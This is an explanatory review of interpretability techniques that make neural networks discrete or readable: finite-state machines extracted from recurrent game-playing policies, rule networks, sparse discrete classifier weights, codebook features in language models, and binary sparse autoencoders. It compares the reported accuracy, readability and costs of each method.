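Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert a trained policy of this kind into a finite-state machine. They run the policy, record the observation features $f_t$ and the memory vector $h_t$ at every step, and then train one autoencoder on the features and another on the memory vectors. Each autoencoder rounds its encoder's outputs to −1, 0 or 1 before the decoder reconstructs the original vector.

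They chose three levels so that a person could read each output as a negative, zero or positive influence. An ordinary tanh is steep around zero, which makes it hard for the encoder to learn to output 0. The encoder therefore ends in

$$\varphi(x)=1.5\tanh(x)+0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

which also runs from −1 to 1 but has a slope of zero at $x=0$. With rounding to the nearest level, inputs between −0.79 and 0.79 become 0, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh. There is no penalty on non-zero outputs, so the codes are discrete but not necessarily sparse.

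Koul and colleagues then insert one autoencoder between the observation features and the memory update, and the other on the path that carries the memory to the next step. If the imperfect reconstructions lower the score, they fine-tune the network to match the original policy's action probabilities. They could not train a good discrete policy for Atari games from scratch, so this method depends on having a continuous one to copy.

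### Reading off the machine

Running the quantised policy produces a record of which codes followed which. Each distinct memory code becomes a state and each distinct feature code becomes an observation symbol. A table gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol that occurred. The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed output, here an action. A standard algorithm then minimises the machine by merging states it can treat as equivalent. Koul and colleagues also merge symbols that have the same effect in every state.

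The first tests used problems with known answers. In the Mode Counter tasks, an agent has to identify which of four hidden modes is active at each step. In one version the agent needs only the current observation, in another it needs only to count steps, and in a third it needs to do both. In 11 of 12 combinations of task and autoencoder size, the method found the exact minimal machine, with 4 states in the first version and 10 in the others. In the twelfth, the policy was 98% accurate and its minimised machine had 50 states instead of 10.

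The same thing happened with networks that had learned to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. Most of the machines extracted from them shrank from as many as 316 states to the known minimum of 2 to 5. But for one set of strings, a small autoencoder led to 96% accuracy and 115 states, and a larger one to 100% accuracy and 4 states. Another network had to accept strings in which the numbers of 1s and 0s differ by a multiple of three. Three states are enough for this, but the extracted machines had 11 or 12 and were 98–99% accurate. A few errors can evidently make a machine many times larger, probably because it has to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct behaviour.

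Nobody knew the right machines for the six Atari games. The table gives the range over four combinations of autoencoder sizes.

| Game | Original score | Quantised score | States before and after minimising | Symbols before and after minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 → 3–4 | 371–374 → 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 → 24–33 | 1 → 1 |
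| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 → 13–14 | 1,167–2,605 → 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 → 8–11 | 1,514–1,874 → 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 → 6–12 | 1,457–1,921 → 27–35 |

In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The quantised policy didn't press it, and the game timed out. Koul and colleagues attribute the losses in both Breakout and Space Invaders to poor reconstruction of rare but important moments. An autoencoder can have a low average error and still lose the information the policy needs at those moments.

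They inferred how each policy used memory from the shape of its minimised machine. In Pong, each symbol led to the same state whatever the previous state had been, so the policy seemed to react to the current frame without using memory. Freeway and Bowling had only one symbol, so the action depended only on the step number. The Freeway policy always moved up. The other three policies seemed to use both memory and observations.

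### How minimising a machine can mislead

Three years later, two of the same researchers and their colleagues argued in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) that the minimised machines were a poor starting point. They found that minimisation merges states that a person would see as unrelated. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, one state included an early frame full of rewards, a frame with a ghost very close and a frame from near the end of the game.

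A small example suggests why this happens. Suppose a recorded run contains the frames A, B, C and D, with the actions left, right, left and right. The full machine is a chain of four states in which nothing depends on the frames. The smallest machine has two states, "left" and "right", with A and C leading to the first and B and D to the second. Both machines reproduce the run exactly, but the smaller one looks like a policy that reacts to each frame. The states can be merged because the record doesn't show what would happen if, say, frame D came first.

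The Pong results fit this explanation. A decision point is a state from which the next state depends on the observation. One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines had 383 states and no decision points. After minimisation it had three states, all of them decision points. In a game without randomness, either the frame or the step number identifies the moment, so the same behaviour can look like a reaction to frames or like a fixed sequence. The first study may therefore be right that Pong needs no memory, but this does not show that the policy responds usefully to the ball.

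Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine instead and simplify only how they draw it. They replace each unbranched chain of states with one arrow labelled with the chain's length, unroll loops that the policy repeats a fixed number of times, and merge parallel arrows between two states, which leaves only the decision points.

To see what a decision depends on, they take two observations, $o_1$ and $o_2$, that lead to different branches and find the code entries that differ between them. For each such entry, with value $g$ before rounding, a method called integrated gradients gives every pixel $i$ a share $S_i$ of the difference, such that

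$$\sum_i S_i = g(o_1)-g(o_2).$$

Averaging the sizes of these shares over the differing entries highlights the pixels that matter most. In another Pong policy, the simplified machine had one decision point, which the policy reached once per round before entering one of three loops. The policy was branching on the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds. The highlighted pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, so this branching could be mistaken for aiming.

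They tested whether such branches matter by removing them, starting with the least used at each decision point, and sending the policy down the most used branch instead. They left a branch out if the policy maintained its score without it. The table gives results for the smaller of two autoencoder sizes.

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Decision points after minimising instead |
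|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 |
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 |
| SeaQuest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 16 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 |

Removing every decision point did not lower the score of any of the seven Atari policies. Each policy became a fixed list of actions that did not depend on what was on the screen. The same was true of policies trained with a stronger algorithm, including one that scored about 51,000 in Space Invaders, compared with 1,820 for the weaker algorithm.

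Pruning changes the policy, though, so the original networks may still have responded to the screen, but their responses didn't affect the score in games that always unfold the same way. Any such game has a fixed list of actions that does as well as a given policy, but as Danesh and colleagues point out, this didn't guarantee that a trained network could be reduced to such a list so easily. Looking only at the highlighted pixels would have given the wrong impression.

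### Machines that stay large

The three control tasks involve randomness, and two of them produced machines a person can follow. In CartPole, where the goal is to balance a pole on a cart, the pruned machine mostly alternates between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a positive threshold. In Acrobot, where the goal is to swing up a two-part arm, the machine reverses the torque each time the arm can rise no further.

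In Lunar Lander, by contrast, pruning removed only 11 of the 195 decision points, and a diagram with the remaining 184 explains little, even if every arrow in it is correct. The attention tool did show that the distance to the ground mattered more than anything else at most decision points. Minimising the machine lowered the score from 180 to 165, and from 205 to 147 with the larger autoencoder. Such drops would be expected if the merged states agreed on the recorded runs but not on new ones.

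Atari games with added randomness were harder still. Different runs of the same policy went through mostly different states, so the machine kept growing. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the quantiser may be separating situations it should treat as the same, or that the policy may consist of many memorised sequences, with each new observation leading to whichever sequence it most resembles. In the second case, even a better quantiser would not produce a small machine, because the network has no simple strategy to find.

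### Rules over named inputs

Another way to get an exact description is to build the network out of rules, so that none need to be extracted. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a rule network trained by gradient grafting. The network's binarisation layer compares each continuous input with random lower and upper limits (5, 10 or 50 of each) and outputs a 1 for every comparison that holds. The limits stay fixed, but training decides which of them the rules use.

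One or more logical layers follow, with 0-or-1 weights that select the conditions for each rule. Some units join their conditions with "and" and others with "or". Using both can make the rules much shorter. For example, the rule "($a_1$ or $a_2$) and ($a_3$ or $a_4$) and …", with ten such pairs, contains 20 conditions. Rewriting it as a list of alternatives joined by "or" takes $10\times2^{10}=10{,}240$ conditions. The last layer is linear, and its continuous weights set how much each rule counts for each class.

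One complete model predicts whether patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. It has only six rules.

| Rule | Weight for no Alzheimer's | Weight for Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| AV45 brain scan > 1.222 and entorhinal volume ≤ 3,874 | −0.24 | 0.80 |
| FAQ test > 0.5 and ADAS13 test > 15.5 | −0.51 | 0.74 |
| FDG brain scan > 1.24 and hippocampus volume > 5,900 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
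| Amyloid-beta > 573.2, hippocampus volume > 6,128 and CDRSB test ≤ 1.75 | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| AV45 brain scan > 1.176 and tau > 201.5 | −0.41 | 0.21 |
| LDELTOTAL test > 3.5 | 0.36 | −0.29 |
| (constant) | 0.00 | 0.40 |

For a patient who meets only the first two rules, the score for Alzheimer's is $0.40+0.80+0.74=1.94$ and the score against is $-0.75$. The model's F1 score is 0.87, close to the method's average of 0.85 on this dataset.

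Unlike most classifiers, this model could be checked by hand by a doctor. Wang and colleagues add that doctors can clearly see the cutoff values, but these deserve some caution because training could only pick the most useful of the random limits available. The two cutoffs for hippocampus volume, 5,900 and 6,128, may differ for no medical reason, and another set of random limits would give other numbers.

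The rules are also accurate. Across 14 datasets, the method's average rank among 15 classifiers was 2.5, ahead of XGBoost (3.5) and LightGBM (3.9), which each combine many decision trees. The next-best interpretable method averaged 9.3. Wang and colleagues don't claim a significant advantage over XGBoost or LightGBM, but matching them with readable rules is impressive.

Size is again the difficulty. In the original version of the method, Wang and colleagues found that the average rule had fewer than 7 conditions on most datasets, but 35 on photographs of clothing and 38 on a dataset of Facebook pages. Average length also doesn't measure the number of rules, and a weakly regularised network has many rules with small weights. They suggest reading the rules with large weights first. This is sensible, but fifty rules with a weight of 0.02 can together outweigh one with a weight of 0.9, so a reader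 who stops early could misunderstand a prediction.

The Alzheimer's model is readable mainly because its inputs already have names. The inputs for the clothing photographs are single pixels, so a rule about 35 of them means little on its own. Wang and colleagues had to combine the top ten rules for each class into a picture to see that sleeves distinguish pullovers from T-shirts.

### Making the connections discrete

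An image classifier needs higher-level features than pixels, which a deep network can supply. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) leave those features continuous and discretise only the weights from features to classes. Each weight is $-\alpha$, 0 or $\alpha$, so a feature counts against a class, is irrelevant to it or counts in its favour.

As in QPM, the group's later method, they choose 50 features from a trained network, fix the connections to the classes and fine-tune the rest. For 200 bird species, they keep the 1,000 weights with the largest absolute values in a sparse final layer, an average of five per species, and set the others to zero. The number $\alpha$ is the average size of the weights they keep. They repeat the cycle of fitting the connections and fine-tuning four times.

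QPM has no negative weights or per-class constant terms, so two classes differ only in which features they use. The table comes from Norrenbrock and colleagues' comparison of the two models, which used photographs either cropped to the bird or resized. It also includes the SLDD-Model, an earlier design from the same group with sparse but continuous weights.

| Model | Weights | Features per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
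|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | continuous | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| SLDD-Model | continuous | 5 on average | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | $-\alpha$, 0, $\alpha$ | 5 on average | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 0, 1 | exactly 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

Making the weights discrete evidently does almost no harm to accuracy once the connections are sparse. The discrete versions even do slightly better than the continuous one, and most of the loss in accuracy comes from having so few features.

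It is less clear that discrete weights make the features easier to read. In Q-SENN, the values of 80% of features on the bird dataset fell into two clusters, compared with 53% when the weights stayed continuous and 15% in an ordinary network. But on ImageNet, a similar measure of how cleanly feature values split into two clusters was 93.4 for the SLDD-Model, 92.6 for Q-SENN and 89.3 for QPM, against 71.6 for the ordinary network. Sparsity alone seems to account for the effect there.

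Discrete weights also lowered Q-SENN's score for how well features align with human bird attributes, from 3.1 to 2.2. The score is the difference in a feature's average value between images with and without its best attribute, divided by the feature's overall average. A perfect on-or-off detector of an attribute present in a share $p$ of images would score $1/p$, so detectors of rarer attributes can score higher. The drop may only mean that the features became active on more species, which is partly the aim of the design. Still, the lower score is a reason not to assume that two-valued features are closer to human concepts.

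The table of connections isn't enough to determine a prediction either, because the features still vary in strength. Suppose one class's five features have the values 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another's have 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. QPM adds them up and picks the first class, 5 to 4, although only one of its features is present and four of the second class's are. If the features were strictly on or off, a reader could find the predicted class by counting how many of each class's features are present.

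### Giving the symbols meanings

Even a small, exact description is of little use if nobody knows what its symbols stand for. Koul and colleagues did not interpret the states or observation symbols in their Atari machines, and expected that doing so would require new visualisation tools.

Norrenbrock and colleagues tried to name Q-SENN's features automatically with CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. They named each feature after the attribute whose description CLIP matched best to the images that activated the feature most. To check the names, they used human annotations to rank all 312 attributes by how strongly the feature responded to them. The chosen attribute's average rank was 43, against about 157 for a random choice. Among attributes of the same type, such as wing colours, its average rank was 2.7, against 7.3 for a random choice. The names are much better than chance,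 but many are probably wrong or only roughly right. Some features may also represent traits that are missing from the list.

The description can sometimes be useful even without exact names for the features. In QPM's table for ImageNet, Dobermans and Rottweilers share four features and differ only in one, which responds to the head. This suggests that the model would struggle with a Doberman whose head is out of view, and it did classify one such photograph as a Rottweiler. The researchers picked that photograph, though, and did not test whether people could predict the model's errors in general. Their *Q-SENN* paper says that measuring interpretability for humans would require experiments with human subjects.

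## Can a language model work with discrete codes at every layer?

A table of states can describe a small recurrent policy, but a language model passes through too many states to list. Tamkin and colleagues keep the network but restrict what its layers can output. Their method, codebook features, makes a layer's output the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned codebook. If the codes have meanings, a reader can describe what the layer is doing on a given word by naming the active codes.

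### How the codebooks work

Let $a$ be the vector that part of the network would normally output, and let $c_1,\dots,c_C$ be the codes. The codebook compares directions by cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,c_i)=\frac{a\cdot c_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert},$$

and replaces $a$ with the sum of the $k$ most similar codes. Most codebooks have 10,000 codes, and $k$ ranges from 1 to 128.

For example, suppose $a=(4,3)$ and the codes are $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,2)$. Their similarities to $a$ are 0.80, 0.60, 0.99 and 0.18, so with $k=2$ the output is $(2,0)+(1,1)=(3,1)$. The vector $(40,30)$ gives the same output because it points in the same direction. Each code is therefore either on or off, and later layers receive no information about how strongly it matched.

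Quirke and colleagues list several differences between a codebook and an SAE. An SAE selects features by dot product, which grows with the length of $a$, and it has bias terms and separate encoder and decoder weights. A codebook uses each code both as the pattern it matches and as the vector it outputs.

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, MLP blocks process each token separately, and both add their outputs to the stream. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook on the output of each attention head, each MLP block, or both. They don't put one on the stream, because deep networks train better when it is unbroken.

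How much the codes can explain depends on where the codebooks are placed. If only the MLP blocks have codebooks, attention can still move continuous information between tokens. Placing them only on the attention heads means that anything a token's residual stream contains about earlier tokens must have arrived through codes, although the MLP blocks still add continuous vectors to the stream.

### Fine-tuning with codebooks

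Training starts from an ordinary pretrained model and adjusts the model and the codes together. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathcal C(a),\,\mathrm{sg}(a)\big),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $\mathcal C(a)$ is the codebook's output, and $\lambda=1$. The second term is needed because cosine similarity ignores length, so the codes could otherwise keep growing and make training unstable. Because of the stop-gradient, this term moves only the codes, which Tamkin and colleagues found important for preserving the model's abilities. The straight-through estimator carries the gradient past the choice of codes, and only the chosen codes receive an update.

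Fine-tuning the whole model makes a large difference. For a model with 410 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles, next-token accuracy was 46% with the full method. It was 39% when the model started from random weights, 31% when training changed only the codes, and 28% when it also used only the reconstruction loss. Tamkin and colleagues didn't tune each variant thoroughly, and the model that started from random weights wasn't trained on the pretraining data. Still, the rest of the model evidently has to change to work with the bottleneck.

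### A test with known states

The first experiment uses an artificial language with a known structure, produced by a state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine can move to ten others with equal probability. The model reads the states one digit at a time, so it has to combine two digits to identify the current state. Tamkin and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and vectors of 128 numbers, and measured how often the transitions in the models' generated sequences were valid.

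| Codebooks | Active codes ($k$) | Loss | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.179 | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 1 | 1.180 | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 1.269 | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 1.204 | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 1.183 | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 1.178 | 95.82% |

They chose to interpret the model in the third row, which is the easiest to read but also the least accurate. If errors were independent, it would produce ten valid transitions in a row only about 1% of the time, compared with 72% for the original model. No model can get a loss below about 1.15 here, because each two-digit state is chosen from ten equally likely ones. The codebooks at least quadrupled the excess over that minimum, so the raw loss makes the damage look smaller than it is.

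The codes in this model are easy to interpret, though. In the last three MLP blocks, some codes each activate on the second digit of one particular state. When such a code was active, the model was in the expected state 97.1% of the time on average. For each code, Tamkin and colleagues looked for the best single neuron, with a threshold set so that it detected the state as often as the code did. By the same measure, these neurons averaged 70.5%. Other codes respond to a state together with the digit after it, which gives 686 possible combinations in a layer with only 128 neurons. The codebook has therefore separated information that was in superposition. This doesn't show that codes are better than SAE features, because the comparison includes only neurons.

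Tamkin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these codes. For 500 random transitions, they replaced the codes for the current state with those for another state and let the model continue. When they changed the codes in the MLP blocks, the predicted next digits shifted almost entirely to those that follow the new state. Changing the codes in a single MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The same information is evidently present in several places, so editing one code might not change the model's behaviour, even if the person editing it understands what it represents.

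Some codes respond to several states, especially in later layers. States that share a code tend to have similar predictions for the next digit, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest that later layers shift from identifying the state to choosing the output. A code shared by several states looks polysemantic from its inputs alone but may have one clear meaning as a prediction. Other codes had no pattern that the researchers could find.

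Of the 10,000 codes in each codebook, the four MLP blocks used only 11, 1,027, 943 and 247. Starting with fewer codes made the model less accurate, so the extra codes seem to help during training even though most end up unused.

### The cost on ordinary text

The next models were a one-layer model of children's stories (21 million parameters) and the 24-layer Wikipedia model. In the story model, attention codebooks with eight active codes raised the loss from 1.57 to 1.66, and MLP codebooks with 100 active codes didn't raise it. The loss rose more in the larger model. The table gives results on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

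| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 410M, attention, $k=64$ | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M, MLP in 16 groups, $k=64$ | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| 410M, attention, $k=8$ | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| 410M, MLP, $k=100$ | 3.03 | 42.47% |

With eight codes per head, the bottleneck reduces accuracy slightly more than switching to a model with less than half as many parameters does. A loss of 2.74 instead of 2.41 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 28% lower on average (geometric mean). With 64 codes per head, the loss is slightly below the midpoint between those of the two ordinary models.

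The grouped MLP version uses product quantisation, with 16 groups per layer. It recovers most of the loss from MLP codebooks, but partly because Tamkin and colleagues also raised the learning rate for the codes tenfold. If $k$ applies to each group, as their notation suggests, 1,024 codes are active in each layer for every token. The layer itself has only 1,024 dimensions, so a reader would gain little from the sparsity.

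None of the 410M models in the table has codebooks on both attention and MLP blocks. The state-machine results suggest that this combination would need many more active codes. *CodeUnlearn* (2024), a later method for removing information from a language model, places a single codebook after the attention layer and the residual connection, so that nothing can bypass it. The paper reports that performance drops significantly when only one code is active there, so this method also needs several.

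Codebooks also make the model larger and slower. The 410M model has 384 attention heads, each with 10,000 codes of 64 numbers, which adds about 246 million parameters. It generated text at 31% of the original speed, or 49% with a faster search for the best-matching codes. A user who wants readable codes therefore gets the accuracy of the 160M model at less than half the speed of the original 410M model. An SAE avoids these drawbacks because people can run the original model on its own and use the SAE only for analysis.

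### How many codes have a meaning?

Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months after a preposition, names beginning with B, years in the 2000s and units of area. In the children's stories, one code is active around fights, but it sometimes appears on the word "the" next to "quarrel" rather than on "quarrel" itself. They suspect that the model stores information at the positions of nearby words and retrieves it later through attention. A reader who looked only at the word where a code is active would miss this.

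To compare codes with neurons, Tamkin and colleagues selected codes that seemed to have a simple meaning and wrote a text pattern for each, such as four digits beginning with 2. The codes matched these patterns with over 30% higher average precision than the best neurons. They acknowledge that this selection favours the codes, because they wrote the patterns to describe codes they had already understood. On the other hand, they searched every neuron in the network for the best match.

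The test also can't show how many codes are readable. In their summary for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers concede that many codes in the larger model appear uninterpretable at a glance, but they give no figure. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises the method for relying mainly on qualitative evidence, slowing generation and changing the architecture. The first criticism seems fair for the language models, but less so for the state machine, where the meanings are known in advance.

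### Steering the topic

If a code represents a topic, turning it on should make the model write about that topic. Tamkin and colleagues looked for such codes among those active on more than half the tokens in a passage, then read other examples to check that the topic was consistent. They used the attention codebooks with eight active codes. During generation, they replaced either the worst-matching active code in each relevant head or all eight with the topic code. The table shows how often the Wikipedia model's text mentioned each topic.

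| Topic | No steering | One code replaced per head | All codes replaced per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The effect is large, and steering the text to football required changes in only eight of the 384 heads. The topic often came up naturally after several words instead of at once. In the published version, Tamkin and colleagues also report steering the gender of pronouns.

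The measurement is crude, however. A text counted as about video games if it matched the pattern "game", and about football if it matched any of several terms, including "player" and "goal". Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests only 40 texts per condition. Tamkin and colleagues did not score the quality of the steered text, and they describe the children's stories as often incoherent. They also did not compare the method with other ways of steering. The results are good evidence that the chosen codes affect the output, but not that codebooks give better control than a continuous steering vector.

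### Codebooks for unchanged models

Later researchers have mostly returned to fitting a codebook to a model without changing the model. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each token's activation in one layer with one of 400 codes and trains a small transformer to predict the activations four layers later. Layers add to a shared residual stream, so the same information often appears in several of them, and the method is meant to capture it once. During training, it picks at random among the five nearest codes, favouring closer ones, so that more of the codebook is used.

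However, the predictor also receives the unrounded activations through an attention mechanism, so the codes aren't a complete record of what passes between the layers. Garg and colleagues hope that the attention mechanism will carry fine detail and leave the important concepts to the codes, but nothing guarantees this.

They tested the codes on four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, with tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. For each text, they found the most influential word, removed its code's direction from a vector representing the whole text, and measured how much worse a classifier did. Their method caused the largest drop in the classifier's performance in 5 of 12 combinations of model and task, more than any of the four alternatives did. It beat a codebook for a single layer in 9 of the 12, though sometimes by very little.

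On film reviews, removing the code's direction in one model reduced the classifier's accuracy from about 87% to 6%. Since there are only two answers, merely removing the information would have reduced accuracy to about 50%. An accuracy of 6% means that the edit reversed most of the predictions. The code clearly matters to the classifier, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much information the code holds. On the largest model, LLaMA-2-7B, the drops were only 2% to 13%.

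Garg and colleagues also did a small test with people. Fourteen annotators saw word clouds for the codes behind 19 reviews, without the reviews themselves, and guessed whether the model had called each review positive. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for concepts found by clustering. This shows that people could recognise positive and negative codes, but not whether they could understand the finer differences between 400 of them.

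*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler codebook to a model's last layer. Its main advantage is that it scales well. With 500,000 tokens it needed 2.5 GB of memory, compared with 17.5 GB for k-means clustering. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 GB for only 200,000 tokens. On a Qwen model, removing a token's code changed the model's confidence more than removing its strongest SAE feature did. This doesn't show that codes are the better explanation, because a code stands for the whole activation, whereas the strongest SAE feature is only one of several active parts. Yu and colleagues treat codes and SAE features as complementary.

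*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of readable codes. It fitted codebooks of 800 codes to three models of about 8 billion parameters to monitor them for harmful replies. For one codebook, another language model named each code three times, using a different sample of 25 excerpts each time. At least two of the names agreed for 422 of the 796 codes that occurred often enough to test, or 53%. Even with only one active code per token, these 422 codes covered just 46% of the tokens in new text, and the rest received codes without a consistent name. Agreement is also a fairly weak standard, because runs of the same language model can share a mistake.

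The codes were still useful for control. When a token's code was more common in harmful replies, the system shifted the activation towards the average for a similar harmless code. In one test of Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of harmful replies from 87% to 31% for prompts that had originally produced them. The refusal rate for prompts that had received safe replies barely changed (24.8% to 25.4%). However, the system's harm detector also uses a compressed copy of the raw activation, so the codes don't fully explain its decisions.

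### Larger models with built-in bottlenecks

No language model with strictly discrete codes in every layer seems to be much larger than Tamkin and colleagues' model, which has 410 million parameters. The closest successor is the ParityTransformer, which has a sparse bottleneck before every MLP block. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained it with up to 1.3 billion parameters in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Storing a learned list of directions for every layer would take a lot of memory, so the network computes most features' directions from their index numbers. Each coordinate of a direction is positive or negative depending on whether a certain subset of the index number's binary digits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The resulting directions are nearly perpendicular. The network searches through a hierarchy of features, so it doesn't have to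 compare the input with all of them.

This makes the bottleneck practical, though Mack and colleagues estimate that training still takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as it does for an ordinary model. The 1.3B model needed 20 billion tokens of text to reach about the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and each token took 1.2 times as long to process.

The features are sparse but not discrete, because the strength of each active one can vary and can be positive or negative. Mack and colleagues argue that there is "no hidden channel" by which other information could reach the MLP block. Inactive features can't provide such a channel, but the exact strengths of the active ones could.

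Changing the model's answer on three known tasks took fewer edits with the built-in features than with SAE features, which suggests that the model relies more directly on the built-in ones. But the built-in features seem harder to describe, since they scored 0.80 on automated explanations, against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of SAE.

Other recent models use bottlenecks for different purposes or in fewer places. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) averages the hidden states of neighbouring tokens, rounds the averages to codes, and trains the model to predict the next code. This is meant to make the model more capable rather than more readable.

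*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has a single bottleneck between the last layer and the output. The bottleneck uses a library of over 33,000 named concepts, with a separate channel for information that none of them covers. In smaller test models, adding the bottleneck reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. A person can see which concepts contributed to each output token, but the layers that compute those concepts are still an ordinary transformer.

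## Are on-or-off features easier to read than graded ones?

Tamkin and colleagues compared their strictly on-or-off codes only with ordinary neurons. A more useful comparison is with sparse features that can vary in strength. Two groups made that comparison in 2025, and both called their method a binary autoencoder (BAE). Quirke and colleagues advised against binary features for most purposes. Cho, Yang and colleagues, in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, reported that their method gave more interpretable features than any alternative they tried.

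### Early evidence from image classifiers

The idea that binary units might be easier to interpret is older. Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, trained image classifiers whose units became binary gradually. Each unit computes

$$f(y)=\min\big(\max(ky+0.5,\,0),\,1\big),$$

where the slope $k$ is learned. With a small $k$ the response is graded, and with a very large one it is almost a step. The training loss includes $-\log|k|$, which makes the slopes grow, and after training a true step function replaces $f$. In the last hidden layer this cost almost nothing, with an ImageNet accuracy of 56.1% against 56.7% for the ordinary network. Making every layer binary lowered accuracy from 55.1% to 43.3%, or to 49.5% with twice as many channels.

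Wu and colleagues then measured how often each of the last layer's 4,096 units was on for each of the 1,000 classes. Some units were on for every image of certain classes and off for every image of others. One separated animals from man-made objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. Other units followed no obvious grouping. For seven units, they deleted parts of images until the output flipped, to see which parts mattered. One unit responded to butterflies, geese, mushrooms, sailboats and mountains, and they labelled it "wings".

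That label is too favourable, and the study doesn't include a comparison with ordinary units examined in the same way. The layer also wasn't sparse. About 42% of its units were on at a time, so a reader would have to interpret about 1,700 active units for each image.

### Binarising after top-k selection

Quirke and colleagues start from a top-k SAE and add one step:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big[\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})\big]+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

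Binarise turns every positive value that TopK keeps into 1. Suppose $k=2$ and the encoder produces $(3.1,\ 1.4,\ -0.5,\ 0.2)$. TopK gives $(3.1,1.4,0,0)$ and Binarise gives $(1,1,0,0)$, so the decoder vectors of the two active features each get a weight of 1. In a continuous SAE, the first would get more than twice the weight of the second.

The backward pass uses a sigmoid straight-through estimator with a temperature of 2, which made training more stable. Gumbel-softmax gave better reconstructions but was unstable when combined with TopK, so for the Gumbel-softmax variant Quirke and colleagues divided the features into $k$ equal groups and kept the largest in each, a rule they call GroupMax. With the groups $(3.1,1.4)$ and $(-0.5,0.2)$, the code becomes $(1,0,0,1)$. Two features in the same group can never be active together, even if the input contains both concepts.

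Most of the paper's experiments use transcoders with an added linear path from input to output, fitted to the language models SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. The researchers scored 100 features from each of four layers in each model. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote a description of each feature, then applied it to whole passages for the "detection" score and to highlighted tokens for the "fuzzing" score.

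On the smaller model, binary features had fuzzing scores at least as high as continuous ones at every layer and every value of $k$. However, their reconstructions were less accurate, and putting them into the language model increased its next-token loss more than using the continuous features' reconstructions did.

### Features that fire on half of all tokens

Binarisation also produced features that were active very often. At layer 9 of the small model, one binary feature fired on more than half of 10 million tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. The passages that activated such a feature had nothing obvious in common.

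Such features barely affect a plain average, so Quirke and colleagues also weighted each feature's score $F_i$ by how often it fires, $p_i$:

$$\bar F=\frac{\sum_i p_iF_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The advantage of binary features then disappeared on SmolLM2-135M, where continuous features did slightly better. The plain average describes a feature picked at random, whereas the weighted one describes an activation picked at random. The weighted average is more relevant to someone trying to understand what a network does with a particular text.

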